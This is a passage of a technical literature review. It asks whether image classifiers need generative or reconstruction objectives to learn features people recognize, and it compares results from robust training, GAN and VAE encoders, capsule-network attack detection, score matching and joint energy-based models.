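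Another experiment from the same month supports the same conclusion. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) produced recognizable pictures from ordinary CLIP encoders with no robust training. The method represents an image as a sum of layers at resolutions from 1 by 1 to 224 by 224 pixels and optimizes all the layers together, randomly shifting the image and adding noise at each step. Given a caption about a volcanic eruption in Iceland, it produced plausible landscapes with plumes of smoke. Optimizing the pixels directly produced noise, and using random shifts and added noise without the layers produced only partial structure. The method could also recover much of a photograph's content and style from its 512-number CLIP code.

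The layers favor smooth, large-scale structure but contain no information about volcanoes, so that information must have come from CLIP. An ordinary encoder can therefore represent recognizable features. Its code for a photograph may distinguish it well from other natural images, even though a great many unnatural images share that code. Robust training appears to remove these unnatural matches more than it adds missing features.

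Fort and Whitaker describe their result as evidence that discriminative models have hidden generative abilities. If they are right, CLIP acquired these abilities without a generative objective, which counts against the claim that models need one to *represent* salient features. The result is weaker evidence against the claim that models need one to *rely* on those features, since the same encoders still respond to noise. Fort and Whitaker also found that some CLIP models worked very badly as generators for no obvious reason.

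Other recent work improves the pictures by using more information about real images, which, as usual, makes it harder to judge how much the network itself contributes. *VITAL* (2025) matches the distribution of a network's features on the generated image to their distribution on real ones, and reports clearer visualizations in two user studies.

### Limits of the evidence from pictures

The researchers who made most of these pictures also judged them. Santurkar, Engstrom and their colleagues showed random samples and random units, which guards against choosing flattering examples, but researchers could still judge their own pictures too generously. A solar dish is easier to recognize in a picture if you already know it is supposed to be there. A better test would show strangers unlabeled pictures from robust and ordinary networks and ask them to name the objects. The study by Ross and Doshi-Velez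 was close to this, but it had eleven participants and used only digits.

Nearly every experiment used an ordinary network as the baseline. This is the right comparison for testing whether robust training has an effect, and it is enough for a counterexample to the claim that classifiers need generative objectives. It does not show whether adding a generative term would improve a classifier that is already robust. The comparison with BigGAN does not answer that question either, because it concerns the quality of generated images, not the features a classifier learns.

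The pictures also show what would raise a network's output, which may differ from what determined its answer on a particular photograph. A unit that responds most strongly to stripes might respond weakly to many other things, and those weak responses could decide the label on an ordinary photograph of a zebra. Testing this would require erasing only the stripes from photographs of zebras and checking whether the classifier changed its answer.

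## Classifiers that use features from GANs, VAEs and reconstruction losses

Robust training can produce recognizable features without a generative loss, but a generative loss might still help. Some researchers train a generative model on unlabeled images and then fit a simple classifier to its features. Others train a single network to both label and reconstruct images. Both groups have mostly measured accuracy, which is weak evidence that the features are perceptually meaningful, because standard classifiers are accurate too.

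### GAN discriminators

In *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015) trained a GAN, the DCGAN, without labels on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. They then trained a linear classifier on activations from every layer of the discriminator, and it reached 82.8 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. The best method based on clustering image patches reached 82.0 percent. A convolutional network trained to tell apart heavily distorted copies of different images, with neither labels nor a generative loss, reached 84.3 percent.

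With 1,000 labeled photographs of house numbers, a classifier using DCGAN features had an error rate of 22.5 percent. Radford and colleagues also trained a network with the same architecture on only the labeled images, and its error rate was 28.9 percent even after they tried 64 settings. This comparison controls for the architecture but not for the data, since the discriminator had also learned from unlabeled images. Another way of using those images might have helped as much.

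Radford and colleagues also trained a DCGAN on three million pictures of bedrooms and traced the activations of six discriminator features back to the pixels to see what the features responded to. Some responded to beds, while the features of an untrained network showed little structure. They judged the visualizations by eye and did not include an ordinary classifier for comparison.

Their test of the generator was stricter. They marked the windows in 150 generated bedrooms, found the 200 feature maps in one layer that best predicted where the windows were, and switched those maps off. The generator then mostly drew bedrooms without windows, often with other objects in their place. This is good evidence that the generator used a feature people would recognize. But the classifiers for CIFAR-10 and house numbers used the discriminator, which nobody tested this way.

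There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that discriminators learn perceptually meaningful features. Donahue and colleagues pointed out that if the generator matched the data perfectly, the discriminator could output a probability of one half for every image without using the image's content. A discriminator therefore only needs features that separate real images from the generator's current output. Those features might be the shapes of beds, but they could equally be artifacts too faint for people to notice.

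### ALI and BiGAN encoders

ALI and BiGAN train an encoder along with the generator, so a classifier can use the encoder's features instead. Donahue and colleagues compared several ways of training AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and tested the features on PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs in which a classifier has to detect twenty kinds of object. The scores are mean average precision, which is 100 when a classifier ranks every photograph containing an object above every photograph without it.

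| How the network first learned | Only the last layer trained on VOC | Last three layers trained | All layers trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet labels | 77.0 | 78.8 | 78.3 |
| BiGAN | 37.5 | 48.7 | 58.9 |
| Recovering codes from generated images | 36.9 | 47.9 | 57.1 |
| Clustering | 32.0 | 39.2 | 56.6 |
| GAN discriminator | 30.7 | 40.5 | 56.4 |
| Autoencoder, squared pixel error | 24.8 | 16.0 | 53.8 |

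The pixel autoencoder did worst in every column, although it was the only one with a loss for reconstructing photographs. Its score also fell when more layers could adapt, which suggests a problem in training, so the exact size of the gap may not mean much. Clustering, which involves no generative network, did about as well as the discriminator. A BiGAN encoder that received larger images scored higher, at 41.7, 52.5 and 60.3, but still far behind the network trained on labels.

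The ranking disappeared on handwritten digits. When Donahue and colleagues classified each digit by its nearest neighbor among the codes, every method scored between 97.1 and 97.6 percent, with the pixel autoencoders slightly ahead. This fits the argument that squared error favors whatever varies most between images, which in digits is the pen strokes.

Dumoulin and colleagues tested the ALI encoder on images of house numbers, using 1,000 labels. A linear classifier on its features had a 19.1 percent error rate, about three points lower than the DCGAN's. When they also used the labels to train the generative model, the error fell to 7.4 percent. A GAN without an encoder had reached 8.1 percent, plus or minus 1.3 points, in the same setting, so the encoder may have made no difference. Dumoulin and colleagues did not train a version of the network without a generative loss.

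ALI's reconstructions are sharp but often wrong. Dumoulin and colleagues found mistakes in the position, color and style of objects, and in extreme cases the reconstructions showed a different object. They conjectured that the codes leave out the less interesting variation between images. That may be true of position and color, but a salient feature should help a person recognize what an object is.

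### BigBiGAN

In *Large Scale Adversarial Representation Learning*, Donahue and Simonyan (2019) combined the BiGAN design with BigGAN's much stronger generator and trained the resulting model, BigBiGAN, on ImageNet without labels. A linear classifier on its features was 61.3 percent accurate, which matched the best unsupervised methods of the time. The original BiGAN had reached 31.0 percent with a smaller encoder.

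The BigBiGAN paper compares the model with two networks of the same design trained without a generative loss. BigBiGAN's features reached 60.8 percent accuracy, while features from the same layer of a network trained to predict how far an image had been rotated reached 55.4 percent. A network trained from the start on labels reached 76.6 percent. The generative loss therefore worked better than rotation prediction, but much worse than training on labels.

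Donahue and Simonyan also varied the generator while keeping the encoder fixed. Cutting the generator's capacity by a third made its images clearly worse but lowered classification accuracy only from 48.1 to 47.5 percent. Cutting it by two thirds made training unstable, and accuracy fell to 43.6 percent. They concluded that a powerful generator is important for good features, but changing the encoder affected accuracy more in their experiments. With the generator unchanged, a wider encoder of a different design raised accuracy from 50.8 to 57.2 percent, and a higher learning rate for that encoder raised it to 60.2 percent.

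BigBiGAN's reconstructions suggest that its codes keep an image's category, pose and texture but lose the exact pixels. Given a photograph of a dog, the model often drew a different dog of a similar breed, facing the same way. The reconstructions were poor pixel by pixel, with an average error 71 percent as large as the error measured against an unrelated photograph. Such a reconstruction is closer to what a person would remember of a picture than a blurry copy would be.

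The generator had learned to draw plausible objects, so a clear reconstruction of a dog does not show that the encoder recognized the dog by its visible features. The encoder could have produced the same code from a faint pattern that reliably appeared with dogs. Donahue and Simonyan did not test this, which could be done by making small changes to the photograph and checking whether the reconstruction changed to another object. They did look up each photograph's nearest neighbors among the codes. Many neighbors showed the same kind of object in a similar pose, but others seemed to match only in background or color.

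### VAE encoders

VAE features have generally done worse. In *Semi-supervised Learning with Deep Generative Models*, Kingma, Mohamed and colleagues (2014) trained a VAE on images of house numbers, then trained simple classifiers on its codes using 1,000 labels. Radford and colleagues list the results. A nearest-neighbor classifier had an error rate of 77.9 percent on the images themselves and 65.6 percent on the VAE's codes. For a stronger classifier, the error fell from 66.6 to 54.3 percent. The codes were easier to classify than pixels, and adding a second generative model that also used the labels brought the error down to 36.0 percent. A convolutional network trained only on the 1,000 labeled images did better still, at 28.9 percent.

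One reason is that the VAE's loss discourages its codes from storing information. Averaged over images, the Kullback–Leibler term splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\Vert\,p(z)\big)=I(x;z)+D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z)\,\Vert\,p(z)\big)$$

$I(x;z)$ is the *mutual information* between image and code, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. $q(z)$ is the distribution of codes over all images. The loss increases by the amount of information in the code, so training preserves information only if it lowers the reconstruction loss by more. If the decoder can model images well without the code, training may leave parts of the code unused.

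*Learning Representations by Maximizing Mutual Information in Variational Autoencoders* (2019) adds a reward for mutual information to a VAE. The resulting codes were better for classification than those of a plain VAE and two variants, and the model used every entry of the code. In *Learning deep representations by mutual information estimation and maximization*, Hjelm, Fedorov and colleagues (2018) trained an encoder to maximize mutual information with its input directly. The encoder outperformed several popular unsupervised methods, and on some tasks it came close to or matched fully supervised learning. Including local parts of the image in the objective made a large difference. Retaining information can therefore be useful even when the model doesn't reconstruct pixels, though it still matters which information the loss rewards. These comparisons measure only classification accuracy,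 and a code can hold a lot of information that people would never notice.

### Adding a reconstruction loss to a classifier

A *supervised autoencoder* has one encoder $F$ that feeds both a classifier $C$ and a decoder $G$. Its loss has the form

$$\mathcal{L}=L_{\text{label}}\big(C(F(x)),y\big)+\lambda\,L_{\text{rec}}\big(G(F(x)),x\big)$$

and setting $\lambda=0$ gives an ordinary classifier. Le, Patterson and White (2018), in *Supervised autoencoders*, studied this design as a way of improving accuracy on new data. For the linear case they proved that the reconstruction loss limits how much replacing a single training example can change the learned predictor. They then compared supervised autoencoders with the same networks without reconstruction. Adding the loss never hurt performance in their experiments, and sometimes improved it considerably. This is the right comparison for testing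 whether reconstruction helps, but they measured prediction error, not which features the networks used.

Their proof does not imply that the features are salient. A classifier that relies on the average of many faint patterns can be very stable when someone replaces one training example, because every other example contains the same patterns, but it can still fail when someone slightly changes the input.

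Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, added reconstruction to a different kind of classifier. In a *capsule network*, or CapsNet, groups of units called capsules each output a vector instead of a single number. The final layer has one capsule per class. The length of its vector represents how likely it is that the class is present, and its direction represents properties such as slant or thickness, which they called pose. During training, the decoder receives only the vector for the correct class and has to rebuild the image from it. For a digit of class $y$, with $v_k$ the vector for class $k$, the loss is

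$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_k L_k\big(\lVert v_k\rVert,y\big)+0.0005\,\lVert x-G(v_y)\rVert^2$$

$L_k$ penalizes a short vector for the correct class and a long vector for any other class. The small weight multiplies a sum of squared errors over 784 pixels, so it is equivalent to a weight of 0.39 on the average squared error. Weights from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers sum or average the errors in the same way.

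Sabour and colleagues did train a version without reconstruction. On handwritten digits, adding the loss reduced the error rate from 0.35 to 0.25 percent, or about ten fewer mistakes on the 10,000 test images. When they changed the numbers in a capsule one at a time and decoded the results, the digit became thicker, wider or more slanted, so the code contained properties that people can see. But the network chooses a class by comparing the lengths of the capsules' vectors, while the directions encode properties such as stroke thickness. The decoder can therefore use these properties even if they don't affect the classification.

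### Detecting adversarial images by reconstruction

Capsule networks led to the only direct test with people of whether a classifier with a reconstruction loss uses salient features. Frosst, Sabour and Hinton (2018), in *DARCCC*, started from the idea that an adversarial image does not look like the class the network assigns to it. Reconstructing it from that class's capsule should therefore give a poor copy. They flagged an image if

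$$\lVert x-G(v_{f(x)})\rVert_2>\theta$$

where $f(x)$ is the predicted class. They chose the threshold $\theta$ so that the check would wrongly flag 5 percent of normal images.

Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*, tested the check more thoroughly. They compared a CapsNet with two ordinary convolutional networks (CNNs) that had the same number of weights and similar accuracy. One CNN reconstructed each image from only the units belonging to the predicted class, as the CapsNet did, and the other used its entire last hidden layer. They used two attacks that tried to make each network assign a chosen wrong label to handwritten digits. The standard attack targeted only the classifier, while the *reconstructive attack* also reduced the reconstruction error so that the image would not be flagged.

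| Network | Standard attack: fooled the classifier | Also passed the check | Reconstructive attack: fooled the classifier | Also passed the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CapsNet | 86% | 0% | 50.7% | 33.7% |
| CNN, reconstruction by class | 95% | 0% | 98.6% | 68.1% |
| CNN, reconstruction from whole layer | 100% | 0% | 95.5% | 71.2% |

The check caught every standard attack in this test, but the reconstruction loss did not keep the classifiers from being fooled. The defense was weaker on images of house numbers, where 79.2 percent of reconstructive attacks fooled the CapsNet and evaded its check, compared with 97.9 and 99.3 percent for the CNNs.

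Qin and colleagues then looked at random examples of house numbers that had defeated both. Many of the images made to fool the CapsNet into classifying them as "0" did look like zeros. They gave no count, and acknowledged in an earlier version of the paper that some of the images did not resemble the target. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing, attacks on the CapsNet mostly succeeded between similar classes. They could get it to classify an ankle boot as a sandal or a sneaker, but hardly anything else. The success of attacks on the CNNs depended much less on how similar the classes looked.

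They took these results as a sign that CapsNets use features closer to those people use. That may be right, but the results are weak evidence that reconstruction produces such features, because all three networks had a reconstruction loss. If the loss alone produced salient features, it should have done so in the CNNs too, but images that resembled the target class were rare for them. The comparison included no CapsNet without reconstruction, so the effect could come from the capsules alone or from combining them with the loss.

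Qin and colleagues' test on damaged digits also counts against their interpretation. The changes they used do not seem to affect how well people read the digits. With simulated fog, the CapsNet misclassified 83.7 percent of digits and the CNNs about 66 percent. With frost, the figures were 70.6 percent and about 37 percent. The CapsNet's check flagged essentially all of its mistakes, but a classifier that relied on the same features as people should not have made so many.

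### How often people saw the target class

Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2020) measured the resemblance in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks*. They added background capsules to the CapsNet, along with a loss that trained the network to give a reconstruction the same label as the original image. They used two further checks. One flagged an image if another class's capsule reconstructed it better than the predicted class's did. The other flagged an image if the network gave its reconstruction a different label.

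Qin and colleagues recruited people online to label 1,500 pictures of house numbers, some clean and some attacked. Five people labeled each picture, and the researchers counted only pictures on which all five agreed. The attacks changed no pixel by more than 16 on the 0 to 255 scale. People saw the attack's target digit in 69.7 percent of the attacked pictures that fooled the capsule network and passed all the checks, compared with 14.3 percent of those that fooled an ordinary CNN. In both cases, the attacker built the pictures using a separate copy of the network. When the attacker had full access to the capsule network itself, fewer of the successful pictures looked like the target.

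The difference is large, and it comes from people's answers rather than the researchers' own impressions. The CNN had the same layers except for the capsules, but it also lacked the reconstruction loss, the consistency loss and the checks. Any of these could have caused the difference.

The checks are the most likely alternative explanation, because they remove images that do not look like the target. Suppose 100 attacks fool a classifier, but only 10 of the images look like the target class. If the checks let through 8 of those 10 and 3 of the other 90, then 73 percent of the undetected images (8 of 11) will look like the target, compared with 10 percent of all the images that fooled the classifier. The checks removed enough attacks in the actual results that they could have had this effect. With full access to the network, standard attacks fooled the capsule classifier on 96 percent of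 house numbers, but fewer than 10 percent also passed the checks.

The attack itself may add to the resemblance. To pass the checks, an attacker has to change the image until the target class's capsule can reconstruct it well, which pulls the image toward the recognizable digits the decoder was trained to produce. Qin and colleagues wrote in the earlier version of their first paper that standard attacks, which don't take the decoder into account, did not make images look like the target. So the 69.7 percent is good evidence that a classifier and a reconstruction check together are sensitive to visible features, but not that the classifier learned to use them.

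A fairer test would use only standard attacks on two capsule classifiers, one with the reconstruction loss and one without, and show people every image that fooled either one. Ross and Doshi-Velez's study was closer to this design, because their networks with a gradient penalty had no check that filtered the images. On house numbers, the penalty made people only about six percentage points more likely to choose the attack's label. The attacks differed too much for a direct comparison with capsules, but the smaller gap shows why a filter could matter.

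The effect was also weaker on photographs. On CIFAR-10, Qin and colleagues allowed larger changes and showed one selected success for each class, but said the attacked images did not reliably resemble the target. Their 2019 paper had warned that reconstructing an entire ImageNet photograph from a capsule for one object "seems misguided", since the background is not part of the object. They also noted that photographs with similar content can be far apart in pixel distance.

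### Masked autoencoders and recent comparisons

Masked autoencoders are the most successful recent use of reconstruction in image recognition. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) hid three quarters of the patches in each ImageNet photograph, trained a vision transformer to predict their pixels, and then trained the whole network on labels. A large transformer reached 84.9 percent accuracy this way, compared with 82.5 percent for the same network trained on labels from the start. Reconstruction gave the network a useful starting point, but training on labels could have changed any of its features, and accuracy does not show which features the final classifier relied on.

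The results from 2025 and 2026 depend strongly on the task. Predicting pixels did better than other pretraining on handwriting (Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza) and depth (Yang and colleagues), but worse on corrupted photographs (Van Assel and colleagues). People can see depth, so the depth result is relevant to whether a code contains visible properties. None of the three comparisons tested whether a classifier's mistakes or input-gradients followed features that people recognize.

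Medical images are a case where recognizable features would be especially useful. Listone and Murano (2025), in *Latent Space Analysis for Interpretable Uncertainty in Melanoma Classification*, trained a VAE with a GAN discriminator and a label classifier to separate melanomas from harmless moles. Their combined loss was

$$\mathcal{L}=L_{\text{rec}}+\lambda_{\text{KL}}L_{\text{KL}}+50\,L_{\text{label}}+150\,L_{\text{adv}}$$

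where $L_{\text{adv}}$ rewards reconstructions that the discriminator takes for real images. The weight $\lambda_{\text{KL}}$ rose from 0 to 1 early in training. They chose the large weights on the label and adversarial losses to keep reconstruction from dominating. A separate classifier then used the 256-number codes. It was 81.3 percent accurate, compared with 84.8 percent for a ResNet-50 trained directly to classify. They did not train their own network without the reconstruction loss, so the cost or benefit of that loss is unknown.

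Listone and Murano accepted the lower accuracy because a doctor could use the codes to find similar past cases. Of the five nearest cases to each melanoma, 44.7 percent were also melanomas, compared with 26 percent of the archive. This shows that the codes carry information about the diagnosis, as expected when the loss included the diagnosis, but not that the retrieved lesions looked alike. To show that, dermatologists would have to judge the similarity of the pictures without knowing the diagnoses, and do the same for cases retrieved with the ResNet-50's features.

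## Experiments that vary a generative term inside one classifier

A fair test of whether a generative term helps must use the same classifier and change only its objective. A few groups have done this, adding either a density term or a loss that trains the classifier's input-gradients toward a chosen target. None tested the reconstruction loss used in VAEs and other autoencoders, so their results cannot settle whether it helps.

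### Score matching and its reverse

A classifier's logits imply a density of images, and training on labels does little to constrain that density. Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesized that input-gradients look meaningful when the implied density is close to the real distribution. To test this, they trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and added loss terms that pushed the implied density toward the data or away from it.

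Score matching requires the Hessian trace, which is expensive to compute for an image with thousands of pixel values. Srinivas and Fleuret estimated it by adding random noise $v$, with variance $\sigma^2$ in each pixel, and recording how the logit for the correct class changed:

$$h(x)=\frac{2}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{v}\big[g(x+v)_y-g(x)_y\big]$$

Noise in opposite directions cancels the effect of the logit's slope, so on average only its curvature remains. For a single pixel and the logit $-2x^2$, the average change is $-2\sigma^2$ and $h$ is $-4$, which is the second derivative. A negative $h$ means that noise lowers the logit, as it should if real images lie at peaks of the implied density. The training loss was

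$$\ell(g(x),y)+\lambda\Big(h(x)+\tfrac12\lVert\nabla_x g(x)_y\rVert^2+\mu\,h(x)^2\Big)$$

The term with $\mu$ keeps training stable. Without it, the network can push $h$ toward minus infinity by placing an extremely narrow peak on every training image.

*Anti-score-matching* rewards a large positive $h$ instead, up to a limit of 1,000. The logit then curves upward around real images, so noisy copies become more probable than the originals. At the limit, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each pixel raises the logit by about 5, which multiplies the implied density by about 150.

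Srinivas and Fleuret also trained a network with gradient-norm regularization, which leaves out $h$. They then generated images from all four networks by starting from random inputs and following the gradient of one class's logit. A separately trained classifier predicted the class of each image.

| Training | Accuracy on photographs | Generated images recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 59.5% |
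| Anti-score-matching | 74.9% | 16.4% |
| Score matching | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Gradient-norm regularization | 76.6% | 80.1% |

The network trained with score matching did better than the ordinary network, and the one trained with anti-score-matching did much worse. All three used the same architecture and data, so the result supports the claim that a density term affects what a classifier's gradients contain.

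The gradient-norm regularization result counts against the claim that a density term is necessary. Penalizing the gradient without the Hessian trace doesn't fit a distribution, yet the network trained this way had the most recognizable images and lost less accuracy than the score-matched one. The score-matching loss also contains a gradient penalty, so some of its benefit may have come from that penalty rather than from the trace term that makes it generative.

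However, the order of the two best networks depends on tuning. In a search over 20 combinations of $\lambda$ and $\mu$, the best score-matched network reached 85.6 percent, with 75.4 percent accuracy on photographs. Changing either weight by a factor of ten from that setting lowered the score to between 64 and 72 percent, and seven of the 20 combinations did worse than the ordinary network. Srinivas and Fleuret reported only one setting for gradient-norm regularization, so these numbers don't show which method would do better with equal tuning. The objection to necessity doesn't depend on which is better, because it rests only on the improvement from 59.5 to 80.1 percent without a density term.

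The scores warrant caution for two reasons. First, the network that judged the images correctly classified 59.5 percent of the ordinary network's images, even though these were noisy and guessing would be right 1 percent of the time, so it must have responded partly to patterns that people don't see. Srinivas and Fleuret acknowledged that none of the generated images were realistic. Second, anti-score-matching makes the logit curve sharply around real images, so its low score may show only that rough functions have noisy gradients, which supporters of the robustness explanation would also expect.

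### Deleting the pixels that matter least

Srinivas and Fleuret also tested the gradients without generating images. They ranked a photograph's pixels by gradient size, replaced the lowest-ranked ones with the image's average value, and measured how much accuracy the network kept. If the ranking is good, replacing those pixels should barely reduce accuracy. The score-matched and gradient-regularized networks did best, and the anti-score-matched network did worst.

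Robust networks might tolerate deleted pixels better regardless of their gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore used the gradients of all four networks to choose which pixels to delete, but measured accuracy only on the ordinary network. The same two methods performed best, and their gradients were better than the ordinary network's own at identifying pixels it could do without. The results on CIFAR-10 were similar.

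The regularized networks' gradients explain the ordinary classifier better than its own gradients do, which is odd. A probable explanation is that the regularized networks' gradients show where the useful content of a photograph is, and that the ordinary network uses that content too. This would fit the feature leakage that Shah and colleagues found in ordinary networks' gradients.

That reading limits what the experiment can show about salient features. Score matching acts on the logits, including a component they all share that doesn't affect predictions. It could therefore make the gradients cleaner while the classifier kept using much the same features. Accuracy fell from 78.0 to 72.2 percent, so the predictions did change, but this doesn't show that they came to depend more on what people notice.

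### Training gradients toward chosen targets

If robust classifiers have recognizable gradients, perhaps training a classifier to have them makes it robust. Chan, Tay and colleagues (2019), in *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness*, tried this with a GAN loss. They passed the classifier's loss gradient through a small layer that adjusted its pixel values and trained a discriminator to tell the result from real training images. They trained the classifier both to label images correctly and to fool the discriminator.

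Chan and colleagues proved that the GAN loss reaches its minimum when the adjusted gradient is a copy of the input. None of the other experiments here comes closer to reconstruction. But the discriminator receives one image at a time, with no information about which photograph a gradient came from, so a gradient can also pass as real without copying its input.

On handwritten digits, the method raised accuracy under a 40-step attack from 0 to 98.1 percent. But the attack follows the loss gradient, which the method alters, so training may have made the attack less effective without making the network as robust as that accuracy suggests.

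Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, used a wider range of attacks and a simpler loss. For an image $x$ and each possible class $t$, they chose a target direction $d_t(x)$ and penalized the angle between it and the gradient of that class's logit:

$$\ell(g(x),y)+\lambda\sum_t\Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla_x g(x)_t,\,d_t(x)\big)\Big)$$

They trained only on unaltered images and did not penalize the size of the gradient, so this was neither adversarial training nor gradient-norm regularization.

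Three of their targets had the form $d_t(x)=r_t-x$, which points from the image toward a representative $r_t$ of the class. This $r_t$ was an arbitrary training image from the class, the average of all its training images, or the image most similar to $x$ in a sample of the class. The fourth target was a diffusion model's score for images of the class minus its score for images in general, which estimates the gradient an ideal classifier would have. Ganz and colleagues computed this difference at a medium noise level, because the two scores are nearly identical at low noise, and at high noise their difference depends little on the particular photograph.

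The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, with and without an attack that can change an image by a total distance of 0.5. ViT stands for vision transformer.

| Training | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18, attacked | ViT | ViT, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 0.0% | 80.5% | 0.9% |
| One image | 79.5% | 46.6% | 78.1% | 15.5% |
| Class average | 81.4% | 47.3% | 79.0% | 13.7% |
| Most similar image | 80.7% | 42.1% | 79.0% | 13.9% |
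| Diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% | 85.8% | 61.0% |
| Adversarial training | 86.8% | 60.8% | 72.8% | 43.0% |

All the targets made the classifiers more robust, including those that needed no trained generative model. This added robustness is better evidence that the classifier changed than a cleaner gradient picture would be, because accuracy under attack depends on the predictions, not on the part common to all the logits.

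Even the simple targets assume something about the distribution of images. The direction $r_t-x$ is the score of a normal distribution centered on $r_t$ with equal spread in every direction, so using the class average as $r_t$ amounts to a very crude density model. But a normal distribution centered on one arbitrary photograph captures almost nothing about how images are distributed, and on the ResNet that target worked about as well as the class average. The targets more likely work because they change slowly as the image changes, so a classifier that follows them has to be smooth.

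The diffusion model's targets were clearly better, especially for the vision transformer, where they raised accuracy under attack to 61.0 percent, compared with about 15 percent for the simple targets. They also improved its accuracy on unaltered images, which Ganz and colleagues attribute to the extra constraint on a flexible network with little training data. On STL, a set of larger photographs with only 5,000 training images, accuracy under attack was 66.0 percent with the diffusion model, 58.9 percent with the class average and 46.0 percent with adversarial training. A good generative model can therefore provide useful training targets, particularly when data are scarce.

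It is less clear that the better targets also led to more salient features. Ganz and colleagues judged alignment by making large changes to images and looking for features of the target class by eye. They found such features with the simple targets too, and the features became more convincing as the weight $\lambda$ grew. But these networks had trained on gradients chosen because they looked right, so recognizable results show mainly that the training worked. Alignment also didn't guarantee much robustness. The simple targets improved the transformer's gradients, but it still misclassified about 85 percent of attacked images.

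Ganz and colleagues also added their loss to classifiers that were already receiving adversarial training. Accuracy under the kind of attack used in training rose from 60.8 to 61.7 percent, and from 43.5 to 45.8 percent with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. The gains were larger for attacks not used in training, at 3.9 and 5.3 points respectively. So better gradients still help a robust classifier resist attacks, though much less than they help an ordinary one.

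### Joint energy-based models as classifiers

A joint energy-based model (JEM) adds a density term without needing another model to supply targets. When Grathwohl and colleagues trained one on CIFAR-10 in 2019, each update produced a sample from the model by taking 20 noisy steps through image space. The classifier reached 92.9 percent accuracy, slightly less than the same network trained without the density term, which reached about 93.6 percent.

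The practical drawbacks were greater. Grathwohl and colleagues reported that training regularly diverged and they had to restart it with a lower learning rate or stronger regularization. The extra sampling also makes each update much slower than in ordinary training.

One experiment compared the features of three networks by starting from noise and changing the image until the network gave "car" a probability above 90 percent. The ordinary classifier reached that threshold on unstructured noise. The adversarially trained ResNet's images had some structure but still looked unrealistic, while the images from the joint energy-based model (JEM) had visible parts of cars. On its face, this suggests that a density term contributes something to the features that robustness alone does not.

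The comparison is weak, however, because it covered only one class and the adversarially trained network had a different architecture. It also favored the JEM, whose training lowers the density at samples that begin as noise, while adversarial training never uses images far from real photographs. A network can learn to make low-confidence predictions on noise without changing which features it uses to classify photographs.

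### Eleven mixtures and six comparisons with people

The most complete experiment of this kind is *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, from May 2026, which varies the weight of the density term in a JEM and compares the results with human judgments. Its loss is

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{label}}+\alpha\,c\,L_{\text{density}}$$

At $\alpha=0$ the network learns only from labels, and at $\alpha=1$ it learns only the density of images. The factor $c$ rescales the density term so that both losses affect the weights by comparable amounts. Without it, one loss could outweigh the other by orders of magnitude, and $\alpha=0.5$ would not balance them evenly. The researchers trained eleven networks for each dataset, raising $\alpha$ in steps of 0.1, and repeated most of the series with a second random seed.

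They used six existing benchmarks:

| What people did | Best $\alpha$ |
|---|---|
| Marked the parts of a photograph that helped them recognize the object | 0.3 |
| Rated how glossy a surface looked | 0.5 |
| Named objects in distorted photographs, where the measure is error consistency | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Named objects whose shape and texture conflicted | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Compared distorted patches of images with the originals | 0.6 |
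| Labeled small photographs, sometimes disagreeing with one another | 0.8 |

On every benchmark, an intermediate value of $\alpha$ worked better than either end of its range. Of the two tests with distorted patches, the network with $\alpha=0.6$ had the highest score on one and scored 57.5 on the other, slightly below the 58.4 of the best ordinary classifier. In the test that used marked regions, maps of what influenced the network were scattered at $\alpha=0$, concentrated on the object at 0.3 and less focused again at higher values.

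The researchers suggest an explanation for the spread. People who mark useful regions look for whatever separates one class from another, and training on labels rewards the same thing. People disagree about a label when an image is unusual, and a density model can represent how unusual an image is. The researchers thought of this explanation after seeing the results and say it still needs testing.

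### The reversal on gloss

Storrs, Anderson and Fleming (2021) introduced the gloss benchmark in *Unsupervised learning predicts human perception and misperception of gloss*. They rendered 10,000 images of bumpy surfaces under varied lighting and trained two kinds of network on them. One was a *PixelVAE*, which compresses an image into a short code and predicts each pixel from that code and the pixels before it. The other was a ResNet trained on labels to tell glossy surfaces from matte ones.

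A simple classifier could identify glossiness from either the PixelVAEs' or the ResNets' codes with more than 99 percent accuracy. But when 20 people rated 50 new surfaces, the PixelVAEs accounted for 84 percent of the variation in their average ratings, compared with 40 percent for the ResNets. The PixelVAEs also made some of the same mistakes as people about how glossy a surface was. This looked like good evidence that generative learning leads to more human-like vision.

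But the two networks also had different architectures. Among the JEMs, which all had the same architecture, training only on labels gave better agreement with people than training only on density. The mixture at $\alpha=0.5$ agreed best of all the JEMs, and better than both of the original designs. In the clearest comparison, the JEMs and the PixelVAE each had a code of 500 numbers and a similar number of weights, about 37 and 40 million, and the mixture still agreed best.

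The reversal shows that Storrs and colleagues' comparison could not isolate the effect of the objective. Their generative objective may still have been useful, because it differs from a JEM's density term. Unlike a JEM, a PixelVAE has to pass information about the whole image through its code. The researchers also used slightly softened labels for the JEMs, which discourage extreme answers and may have helped the models match people's graded ratings. Testing the original claim properly would require a PixelVAE with a label loss whose weight could be varied in the same way.

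### Whether the best mixture lies in the middle

No benchmark favored an endpoint, but this is weak evidence for intermediate values of $\alpha$ because only two of the eleven networks are endpoints. If $\alpha$ made no difference and the winner on each of six independent benchmarks were random, the endpoints would lose every time with probability $(9/11)^6$, or about 30 percent. Stronger evidence has to come from the size and regularity of the differences, and two or three seeds give only a rough idea of how much these vary by chance.

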